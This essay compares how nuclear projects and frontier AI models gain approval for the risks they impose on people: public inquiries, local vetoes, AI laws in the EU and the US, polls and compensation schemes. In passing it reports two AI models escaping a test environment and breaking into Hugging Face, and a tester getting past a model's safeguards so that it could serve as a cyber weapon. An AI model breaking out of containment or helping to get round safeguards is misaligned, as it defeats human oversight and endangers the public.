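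When Walker announced his consent in March, he told MPs that the chief nuclear inspector had advised him that Chernobyl did not change Layfield's conclusions. He had also tested the economic case against lower coal prices and still found the station the cheapest option (Hansard (1987)). Objectors could read the inspector's advice, but they could not question him as they had questioned witnesses at the inquiry. Tony Benn, a former Energy Secretary, objected that Parliament should make a decision of this size. A later Commons motion asked MPs to welcome the consent Walker had already given.

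The CEGB still needed a licence from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which could refuse one whatever the minister had decided. The industry nominated some members of the commission above the Health and Safety Executive, but the law barred that commission from telling the Executive whether to license a particular plant. A minister could, however, direct the Executive in a specific matter. After the station opened, operators had to shut down each reactor periodically for inspection and needed the Inspectorate's agreement to restart it.

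But the Inspectorate considered only safety. Someone who accepted its estimate of the risk but thought the electricity wasn't worth that risk had to persuade Walker, whose government owned the applicant and also had to approve the investment.

Kay thinks the inquiry wasted time and money as a way to assess costs and benefits, because Layfield had to choose between a well-funded but one-sided case and the incoherent demands of protesters. Kay would have preferred an inquiry team with the resources to investigate for itself. This is a fair criticism, though Layfield did have his own economists and technical assessors. The inquiry did change some things. Walker followed Layfield's recommendation to refuse permission for a new access road, and the call for published guidelines affected every later station.

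### Hinkley Point C

The Health and Safety Executive invited comments on its 1988 guidelines and published all of them that November. By then Michael Barnes was holding an inquiry into another Central Electricity Generating Board reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, where objectors could test the guidelines in public. His report led the Executive to adopt its stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations.

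Objectors had less success in questioning the government. The Executive gave evidence on the tolerability of nuclear risk, but the Energy Secretary declined to (Hansard (1989)). The department's witness was there to clarify existing policy, according to another answer in Hansard (1989). Objectors could therefore challenge the regulator about the size of the risk but had little chance to challenge ministers about whether it was worth taking.

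Barnes recommended consent, and the government gave it on 6 September 1990 (Hansard (1990)). The government published his report the same day, according to The National Archives' *Hinkley Point C Inquiry*, although an MP had asked to see it before the decision. At Sizewell, the public had more than six weeks to respond to Layfield's report. A peer told the House of Lords that every local authority opposed the Hinkley project, and the minister who replied did not dispute this (Hansard (1990)). Under British law, their opposition could lead to an inquiry but not prevent the station.

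Objectors failed to stop the CEGB's project at Hinkley Point, which later ended over money. The government postponed the funding decision to a review in 1994, and the CEGB's design was never built there. The reactors now under construction at the site are of a later design and have a separate permission.

### Communities that can refuse

Sweden gives local councils much more power. SKB, the company that manages the country's nuclear waste, wanted to bury spent fuel at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, and build a plant in Oskarshamn to seal the fuel in canisters. Both councils could veto the application, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*. The national regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, endorsed the plans in January 2018, before either council voted, according to its *Final repository for radioactive waste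 and spent nuclear fuel*.

Two Swedish municipalities agreed to plans for a spent nuclear fuel repository. Oskarshamn agreed in June 2018, and Östhammar agreed in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, according to MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020). Earlier in 2020, 82% of respondents to Östhammar's annual poll had supported the repository (*Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*). After both municipalities agreed, the government and a court gave permission.

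Residents of two other Swedish municipalities, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, voted in local referendums against letting SKB continue its investigations, and SKB looked elsewhere. Swedish law lets the government override a council's veto of a waste repository if the national need is exceptional, but the government did not have to do so at Forsmark.

Under Finnish law, the government cannot give a nuclear waste repository approval in principle unless the host municipality agrees, and Parliament must then confirm the decision. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed in 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and Parliament confirmed the decision in 2001.

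Britain has had more refusals. In 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria voted to continue the search for a repository site in their area, but the county council voted against it, and the search there ended. Under a policy adopted in 2018, a community can withdraw at any point before a "test of public support", such as a local referendum, and the developer cannot seek permission unless the test is passed. Councils in East Yorkshire and Lincolnshire withdrew in 2024 and 2025, long before any test was held.

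The United States took the opposite approach in 1987, when Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, as the law allowed, but Congress overrode the veto by simple majorities. Nevada kept fighting the project in court and in Congress, which later stopped funding it. In 2012 an expert commission appointed by the federal government recommended consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer and can negotiate terms or withdraw. The country still has no repository for spent fuel from power stations.

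A veto does not always prevent construction, and overriding one does not ensure it. Sweden and Finland show that a country can give communities a real power to refuse and still find a site. They don't prove that a veto makes a project easier, because they have only a few cases between them and the host communities already knew the nuclear industry well.

### Why research consent does not transfer

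Medical research has a much stricter rule. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of each human subject "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Under today's rules, researchers must also tell participants what the study involves and let them leave at any time without penalty.

A nuclear reactor operator cannot rely on individual consent from the people who live nearby. Nobody can identify exactly who might be affected by an accident, and the operator cannot limit the risk to those who agreed to it.

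Public procedures can also let people influence what is proposed, which individual consent rarely does. A patient usually accepts or refuses a study that someone else has designed, but residents who take part early enough in planning a nuclear plant can ask for a different site, a safer design or no plant at all. At Sizewell, objectors helped defeat the access road, but by then the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) had chosen the reactor and the site.

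Britain's policy on radioactive waste repositories partly reproduces an individual's right to withdraw by letting a whole community leave the siting process during the years of investigation. This right would be much less useful once a repository held waste.

### People whom the vote leaves out

At Hinkley Point, the national government approved a nuclear power station that all the local authorities reportedly opposed. Critics call such opposition selfish because the objectors may want the electricity as long as the plant is somewhere else, and if every community refuses, nobody gets any. *The Ethics of NIMBY Conflicts* (2007) responds that this criticism assumes decisions should follow the balance of total benefits and costs, but that the rights of people near the site must sometimes take priority over that balance.

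A limit on individual risk gives people who are outvoted some protection. A local veto protects them more, but a local majority still decides for residents who disagree. Seven councillors in Östhammar voted against the repository, and the residents who agreed with them will have it anyway. In Cumbria, the result depended on whether the "community" was the boroughs or the county. A local veto does at least ensure that the deciding majority shares much of the exposure, which a national majority usually does not.

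People in another country have no vote. Two large reactors are proposed at Barsebäck, in southern Sweden, close to Copenhagen (Nuclear News, *A flurry of nuclear developments in Sweden*, 2026). An international treaty obliges Sweden to consult Denmark about such projects, but not to obtain its agreement. Danish pressure contributed to the closure of an earlier plant at Barsebäck, so diplomacy can help, but only people whose government takes up their case. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, and described this risk as one that "exists and is accepted", without saying who had accepted it.

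Future people cannot vote either, and the Forsmark repository is meant to hold its waste for up to 100,000 years. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused and cannot justify restrictions on inherited genetic changes. The same is probably true of nuclear waste. People today can instead limit the harm they leave behind, and the Executive said nuclear policy had long been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people now. Refusing a repository for existing spent fuel also leaves a risk to later generations, who would have to keep guarding the fuel at the surface. That argument does not apply to producing more spent fuel.

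### Poverty and dependence

A community may agree to a risk because it badly needs jobs. Östhammar, Oskarshamn and Eurajoki all had nuclear plants before they agreed to take waste facilities. The votes alone cannot show whether residents agreed because they understood the industry better than most people or because they depended on it too much to refuse.

The refusals in Storuman and Malå suggest that communities with few other prospects can still say no. Ignoring a poor community's agreement because it is poor would also be patronising. A better test is what the community would lose by refusing. If a town would lose its clinic or school, its agreement shows little about what it thinks of the risk. The government can prevent this by funding basic services whatever the town decides, and by paying for advice independent of the developer.

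### Consultation after the real decision

In August 1982, five months before the Sizewell inquiry opened, the CEGB announced that Hinkley Point C was a "firm commitment", according to the anti-nuclear SCRAM Journal (1987). The CEGB appears to have made its decision before either inquiry had heard any evidence. The same article reports that by March 1983 the Department of Energy no longer saw a sound basis for a large programme of stations. The CEGB never built its reactor at Hinkley Point. A company's commitment is not always final, but it leaves objectors trying to reverse a plan instead of helping to form one.

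One MP protested that a local inquiry had held up Britain's entire energy policy for more than four years (Hansard's *Sizewell B report*). An inquiry limited to a single site would be quicker, but it would be fair only if people had already had a proper say on national policy.

In 2026 the Swedish government proposed a law that would let ministers and municipalities take a position on a new nuclear facility earlier than they do now. It also proposed grants for municipalities to study the issues (World Nuclear News' *Sweden proposes steps to facilitate new nuclear projects*). An early vote comes before the developer has spent so much that stopping seems wasteful, but it may also come before anyone knows how safe the design is. Even in 2020, some councillors in Östhammar wanted to wait for the results of an experiment relevant to the repository. It would help to ask the community twice, once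 before the main investment and again after the safety assessment, provided that it can still refuse the second time.

### What a substitute for consent needs

People need to see the case for accepting the risk while they can still affect the decision. After approving Sizewell B, Walker urged the CEGB to publish its safety reports, but only as far as commercial confidentiality allowed (Hansard, 1987). Some secrets, such as details of a plant's security, are legitimate. When a published report leaves them out, someone independent of the company should read the full version and be free to say whether the missing parts weaken the public case.

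Whoever decides whether to accept a risk should not profit from accepting it. This rules out the operator, but a minister can also have a stake in the result without making money from it. When the Sizewell C nuclear power station came up for approval, energy ministers could not decide because they had promoted the project, so the decision went to another department (Stop Sizewell C's *Sizewell C planning decision rammed through against Planning Inspectorate concerns*). Stop Sizewell C, a campaign group, still feared bias, which was reasonable because both departments belonged to a government that wanted the station. An independent regulator is better placed to judge safety. If the law lets it consider only safety, an elected body still has to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, and its members should have to defend their votes to the people exposed to it.

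Somebody who answers to those people also needs the power to refuse, and a refusal has to stand once it is made. Nevada's veto lasted only until Congress voted to override it. Nuclear News reports that the Swedish parliament removed the municipal veto over uranium mining in June 2026. Any community that had relied on that veto lost its protection without having agreed to anything. A legislature may have good reasons to limit a veto, but it should do so openly and before a particular community has said no.

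Finally, the permission should be open to review, because evidence changes after a hearing closes. A court ruled in a separate case that regulators must consider whether radioactive discharges are justified before authorising them. The pollution inspectorate then had to consult the public again about Sizewell B, years after Walker had approved it (Slater, in *Sizewell B decision*). Review protects people only if somebody can still act on the result. The Inspectorate can keep a reactor shut after an inspection, but once a repository is full, a council that changes its mind can do little except ask for the waste to be dug up.

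## The public's say over frontier AI risk

Under most laws that cover frontier AI models, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The laws differ mainly in who can overrule the developer. None is known to give people exposed to the risk a hearing before the decision, like the one the Sizewell inquiry gave people living near the reactor.

| Rules | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can stop a model | What exposed people can do |
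|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer, which must justify it | The developer, or the European Commission, usually after release | Take part in consultations, if the developer holds any |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, guided by technical standards | The provider, or national authorities, usually after release | Try to influence the standards |
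| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Read what it publishes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Read what it publishes |
| US federal review | Unknown, because the framework is secret | In practice, the administration | Nothing formal |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A developer that signs promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, which involves these steps:

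1. It defines measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities.
2. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier.
3. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps them acceptable.
4. It applies the tiers with a safety margin.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

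Suppose a developer sets a tier at 60 points on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, and its new model scores 52. The safety margin has to allow for abilities the testers failed to bring out and for improvements made after the test. If these could add 10 points, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for attackers who get around the safeguards. But the code doesn't determine whether 60 is the right score for the tier, or how much harm a model at that level may be expected to cause.

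CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define the tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This constrains developers only to a limited extent, because the code lets them update their frameworks without the consent of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must record the change and their reasons, and send the office the new version within five business days. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds within three months in 2026.

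Before releasing a model, the developer must write a report that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold, and how it reached its decision. It normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

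The public gets much less information. Developers publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. They must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input affects their decision to proceed, but a developer can comply by saying it has no such process. Surveys and community consultations are among eight suggested ways of gathering information. Their stated purpose is to find out how models affect people, so a developer could carry them out without asking anyone how much risk they would accept.

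### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says the AI Office can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office describes technical talks with developers as its first choice and reserves its other powers for cases where talks are not enough.

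Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

None of this amounts to a licence. The developer must submit its report by the time it puts the model on the market, and the AI Office may let it submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete case for its safety. A late refusal can still work if the model runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch off access, but it works badly if anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

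The AI Office also needs enough experts to challenge a developer's reasoning. The chairs who drafted the code wanted 100 people in its safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The chairs had assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 developers, so 160 staff would mean at least ten for each, which seems reasonable for questioning companies that employ thousands.

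### Who judges a high-risk system acceptable

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 9 requires measures to ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who judges, but in most cases the provider does, checking its own system against technical standards.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the drafts of this rule in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. The Commission's first draft required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", a strict-sounding phrase that appears to avoid any judgement about costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that it would work, because European regulators had tried it with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an industry standard that interpreted the phrase along the lines of ALARP, and the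 standard's writers then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

Manufacturers still weighed safety against cost under the rule, but it gave them a reason to hide this. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would prefer that manufacturers weigh the two openly, with extra weight on safety, and suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise.

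They also argue that whoever makes these judgements needs civic legitimacy, meaning a recognised right to make them on the public's behalf. The Commission wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". Company engineers have no such mandate, and their employer gains from a lenient judgement. Standards bodies are not much better placed, since their members come mostly from industry and few have experience of human rights. Civil society groups that want to take part often lack the money, eligibility or influence to do so.

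Adopting whatever level of risk the leading companies accept is no solution either. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that in early 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. Google's earlier caution may have been excessive, but competition with OpenAI was not a reason for the public to accept more risk.

The paper therefore calls for affected groups to contribute to these judgements and for a politically legitimate regulator to guide them. The European Parliament's draft partly provided for this by involving outside experts and stakeholders "when relevant". The final article kept the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped the stakeholders. The article's effects will take time to appear because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according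 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Their argument is stronger for frontier models. Someone who loses a loan because of faulty software can at least be identified and may be able to complain, but nobody can identify in advance the people who might die in an attack that a model made easier. Those people therefore depend even more on the legitimacy of whoever accepts the risk for them.

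### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they use. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

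SB 53 sets no limit on the likelihood of a catastrophe, and developers do not need the state's permission to release a model. A company that published a lax framework and followed it would comply.

New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts have long experience of deciding what is unreasonable, so a judge could have disagreed with a developer even though the bill set no numerical limit. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

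*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. Evidence from those checks can then inform stricter laws.

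This is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules yet. It is a weaker reason for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable, because more evidence about how models behave will not settle how much danger Californians should live with. Verification can show that a company kept its promises, but those promises may still allow too much risk.

Much therefore depends on how detailed California expects the frameworks to be, and Singer and colleagues say this choice will shape the system for years. If the state accepts a framework that promises only to keep risk "acceptable", residents will have few specific claims to challenge. The state also has to find people independent of the companies who can check their claims. The report's own contributors show how few there are. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives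 the incident reports.

### Federal release controls

The US government has gone further than either state, without a specific law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government could review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the review focuses on cyber capabilities and national security, and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

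Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos and Fable. The order in effect shut the models down worldwide because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

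Lawfare reports that the administration and Anthropic described the danger very differently. The administration said that someone had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make it work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The comparison with other models is an argument from marginal risk, and the public had no standard for deciding whether it was good enough.

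Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. In its letter, it reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* adds that businesses relying on the models had no notice of either decision and no say in either.

OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and got what Axios described as a green light for a full launch on 8 July. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who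 wrote it, made the case again in Lawfare in October. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also criticised the arrangement, telling Semafor that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Officials finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that several officials, rather than a single agency, take part in each review, and that companies left out of the briefings did not know what the framework contained. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

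The federal government therefore has a practical way to stop a model before release, which the AI Office lacks. The president also answers to voters, unlike developers' chief executives. But voters can't judge how well officials use this power without knowing what risk those officials allow. The power's legal basis is also doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review, export law is a strained fit, partly because the government had abandoned a planned rule that would have covered model weights.

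Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. Some details of a review have to stay secret, such as the exact method of an attack, but the criteria for blocking a model do not, because a company and the public can know them without learning how to build a weapon.

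### Proposals in Congress

Congress could create a proper legal basis for the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress describes two recently introduced bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

A law of this kind could let the government block a release, or it could require developers to get approval first. The difference matters most when the regulator is unsure. If the government can only block, the developer can release the model unless officials find enough evidence of danger in time, whereas under an approval requirement the developer can't release the model until it has made its case. Required approval is therefore closer to British reactor licensing, where the operator has to satisfy the inspectors first.

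Approval at release would still miss some risks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One was an unreleased research prototype. Government evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice such a danger than officials who see only finished products.

A regulator would also need a standard for how much risk to allow. If Congress created a regulator without setting that standard, it would have to choose its own. Britain's Health and Safety Executive did much the same in 1988, but it published its limits and invited comments on them.

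### What people tell pollsters

Polls can show that people want AI controlled without showing how much risk they would accept. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that the public favours strong regulation of AI but ranks it low compared with other issues.

Public support for regulation doesn't establish how much risk people would accept. Someone can be very concerned about a danger and still think the benefits are worth it, as many people do with driving. Someone who wants strict rules for AI may be worried about jobs rather than catastrophe.

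Researchers have asked about acceptable risk more directly, but not in a way that yields a number. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing human-level AI. This is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept, and the respondents were experts in the field, many of whom earn their living from it.

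A survey might do better to ask whether people would accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying from AI in return for stated benefits. Many people find such small probabilities hard to interpret, but the answers would still be useful evidence. They would not be consent, however. If 60% said yes, the other 40% would have refused and would bear the same risk. Even those who said yes would have answered a survey question in a few seconds, with no chance to ask for better terms, and nobody would have to act on the result.

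A widely held opinion can also have little effect if people care more about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that campaigners should talk more about jobs, relationships and mental health, so that politicians feel pressure to act. This may well produce laws, but laws addressing those concerns might do little about engineered pandemics.

Americans' growing distrust of AI increasingly takes the form of anger at data centres, according to the Center for American Progress. Neighbours can campaign against a data centre, as they can against a nuclear waste repository. But a town that keeps a data centre out is just as exposed to the risks from models trained elsewhere.

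### Asking people to deliberate

A citizens' assembly could correct some weaknesses of polls. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, give them time to question experts who disagree with one another, and ask them for a recommendation. An assembly on AI could compare a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in a million, hear how much each would delay AI's benefits, and say who it thought should receive them.

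Experiments with public input on AI have so far mostly dealt with questions other than acceptable risk. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This shows that a developer can turn public input into a technical decision. But the participants were not asked how much danger the company should be allowed to create, and the company decided what to do with their answers.

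The EU's code took shape through public consultation, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. The consultation influenced what developers have to report, but the final text let each developer choose its own risk tiers. No assembly on AI risk appears to have set a limit that a developer or regulator had to follow. Unless developers or regulators have some duty to respond, an assembly would be closer to a careful poll than to the local votes at Östhammar.

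### Who should decide

Developers know the most about their models because they run most of the tests and see how people use the models. A government that relied on outdated or partial information could block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. In the dispute over Fable, the government may have blocked a harmless model, or the company may have underrated a flaw in its own model.

Developers' knowledge of AI risk is a reason to make them supply the evidence, and to hire people who can check it, but it doesn't entitle them to choose the limit on acceptable risk, particularly when a higher limit earns them more money. Similarly, an engineer who can calculate the chance that a dam will fail has no special right to decide whether the town below should accept that risk.

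A better argument for leaving decisions with companies is that law is slow. Europe's high-risk rules will start to apply more than three years after the AI Act became law, and frontier models change greatly in that time. The US government acted within days in June, but without published criteria. A legislature could allow fast action with some accountability by agreeing the criteria in advance and letting officials act when a model meets them. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

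A company that holds back alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, which is Anthropic's main reason for no longer promising to stop. A law that applies to every company in a country removes that problem within its borders, but not between countries. American officials can make the same argument about China that Anthropic makes about its competitors, and a limit that only one government enforces may move development elsewhere without making the world safer.

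This is the strongest case for an international body, because only an agreement covering all the countries with leading developers could stop each country from using the others as an excuse. It is also the hardest arrangement to create, because governments would have to let outsiders inspect an industry they regard as a source of military and economic power. An agreement that took ten years would come too late for many of the models it was meant to govern. National rules are worth having in the meantime, since they can prevent dangers caused by carelessness rather than competition.

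### Countries without influence

About nine in ten people live outside the United States and the European Union. Some live in China, which has its own leading developers, or in countries rich enough that a developer would care about losing their business. Most cannot vote for any government that can make a frontier developer stop.

The order against Anthropic showed how little these people count in the decision. It was meant to protect American security by denying foreigners two models. If Anthropic had been able to carry it out as written, Americans would have kept the benefits while foreigners still bore much of the risk. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes how the order strengthened other governments' wish for AI that Washington can't switch off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating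 access as a security matter gives most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little influence, and allows little public debate.

Building a national AI system may secure a country's access to the benefits, but it doesn't protect the country from models built elsewhere. Banning foreign models doesn't protect it either. If Burkina Faso banned Claude, its clinics would lose the software that helped them spot a rise in pneumonia, and its people would be just as exposed to a pandemic that someone in another country started with an AI model's help.

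Denmark has a right to be consulted about nuclear reactors across the water in Sweden. A similar duty for AI could require a government that reviews frontier models to publish its criteria, invite comments from other countries and respond to them before it approves a model. Those countries would not have a veto, and a powerful government could still approve a model over their objections. But it would have to explain its decision to people it can now put at risk without telling them it has made one.

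## Compensation for people exposed to risk

People who cannot veto a risk may still be able to get money for it. Some payments compensate everyone exposed for bearing the risk, whether or not anything goes wrong, while others compensate only the victims for harm. For the neighbours of the fuel plant described earlier, a yearly payment and a payment for each death could cost the same on average. The yearly payment would give every neighbour something, while the payment for each death would give most of them nothing but provide far more to the families who lose someone.

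### Hazard pay and payments to communities

Hazard pay is the most familiar payment for bearing a risk. The US government adds up to 25% to the basic pay of civilian staff for certain dangerous duties. More often, the extra money is part of the regular wage. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and workers take it only if it pays $1,000 a year more. An employer with 10,000 such workers pays an extra $10 million a year, and the added risk amounts to one expected death a year. US agencies base the dollar value they assign to preventing a death largely on wage differences like this.

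Higher wages compensate workers for risk only if the workers know the risk and could take another job. The economists Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi found in 2010 that Mexican immigrants in the United States faced higher risks at work than native workers and received smaller wage premiums for them. A plant's neighbours are in an even weaker position, because they have no wage to bargain over and cannot end their exposure by resigning.

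Governments and companies sometimes pay the whole community instead. Britain offers areas that join its search for a nuclear waste repository up to £1 million a year for local projects, and up to £2.5 million a year once deep drilling begins. In Sweden, the nuclear industry agreed in 2009 to support projects worth up to 2 billion kronor in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the two municipalities competing for the country's repository. Three-quarters of the benefit was to go to the municipality that lost, to make up for the jobs and investment the winner would get.

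These payments usually go to a council or a local fund. A resident who opposed the project may get a better sports hall but has no say in whether that is a fair exchange.

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

Offering money can also make people less willing to accept a risk. The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a repository for low- and medium-level nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents, and they published the results four years later in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. The interviews went as follows:

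1. The interviewer asked residents to suppose that experts had examined the site and the Swiss parliament had chosen their village. Would they accept the repository at a town meeting? 50.8% said yes.
2. The interviewer repeated the question but added that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, funded by taxpayers across the country. Some residents heard an offer of about $2,175, others $4,350 or $6,525. Support fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no difference.
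3. The interviewer then raised the offer for those who had refused, to as much as $8,700. Only one person changed their mind.

The median household earned about $4,565 a month, so even the lowest offer would have given a family of four nearly two months' income each year. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a similar drop, from 41.0% to 27.4%, in a smaller survey of 206 residents elsewhere.

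Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had crowded out people's sense of civic duty. Many residents were willing to host the waste because the country needed a site somewhere. Once parliament offered to pay, accepting looked like selling their consent, and the money did not make up for the lost motive. The economists also tested two simpler explanations. If residents had refused to get a better price, the higher offers should have persuaded many of them. If they had taken the money as a sign of danger, they should have linked the size of the payment to the size of the risk, but only about 6% did so when asked.

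Later economists have questioned this interpretation. Bolle contrasts it with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people take a high price as evidence that what they are being offered is worth less. A government that offers thousands of dollars a year may seem to know something bad about the site. The 6% figure does not rule out this explanation, because residents could react to that signal without recognising it when an interviewer asks.

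Another weakness of the design is that the same people answered with and without the money, one question after the other, and some may have said no the second time to avoid looking as if they could be bought. Offering money to a random half of the village would have avoided this. The questions were also hypothetical. Research on payment in other settings is mixed. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors drives some of them away, but several later field trials found that rewards increased donations.

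The survey is good evidence that a cash offer can reduce support for a risky project, though not that it usually does. It also suggests that developers should not treat a refusal as a demand for more money, since some residents may think that payment is the wrong response to a danger to their children.

### Paying for harm after a nuclear accident

Nuclear law has the most developed system of payment for harm. Suppose an accident at an American reactor causes $20 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant. The money would come from these sources:

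1. The operator is liable first. International treaties make a nuclear operator strictly liable, meaning that victims do not have to prove carelessness. They also channel liability to the operator, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. The United States gets a similar result by other means. After a serious enough accident the operator must give up most of its legal defences, and its insurance also covers its suppliers.
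2. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
3. The rest of the industry then contributes up to $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion in total. These are the figures of the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American lawmakers.
4. A surcharge of up to 5% on those contributions brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
5. The industry's liability ends there, and the last $3.7 billion is a matter for Congress.

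The second layer is unusual because it has no fund until an accident happens. The Price-Anderson Act, which set up the system in 1957, requires operators to carry insurance with premiums deferred "in whole or major part" until the public's losses exceed the first layer. According to the American Nuclear Society, operators then pay in annual instalments, and the regulator adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years.

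Victims may also have to wait. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first before payouts exceed 15% of the funds. If the money runs out, Congress has committed to deciding whether more relief is needed, but a later Congress could decide against it.

No American accident has come close to the cap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million. But in 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima, for compensation alone, at 9.2 trillion yen, or about $60 billion, nearly four times what the American system would provide.

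### Does the cap subsidise the operator?

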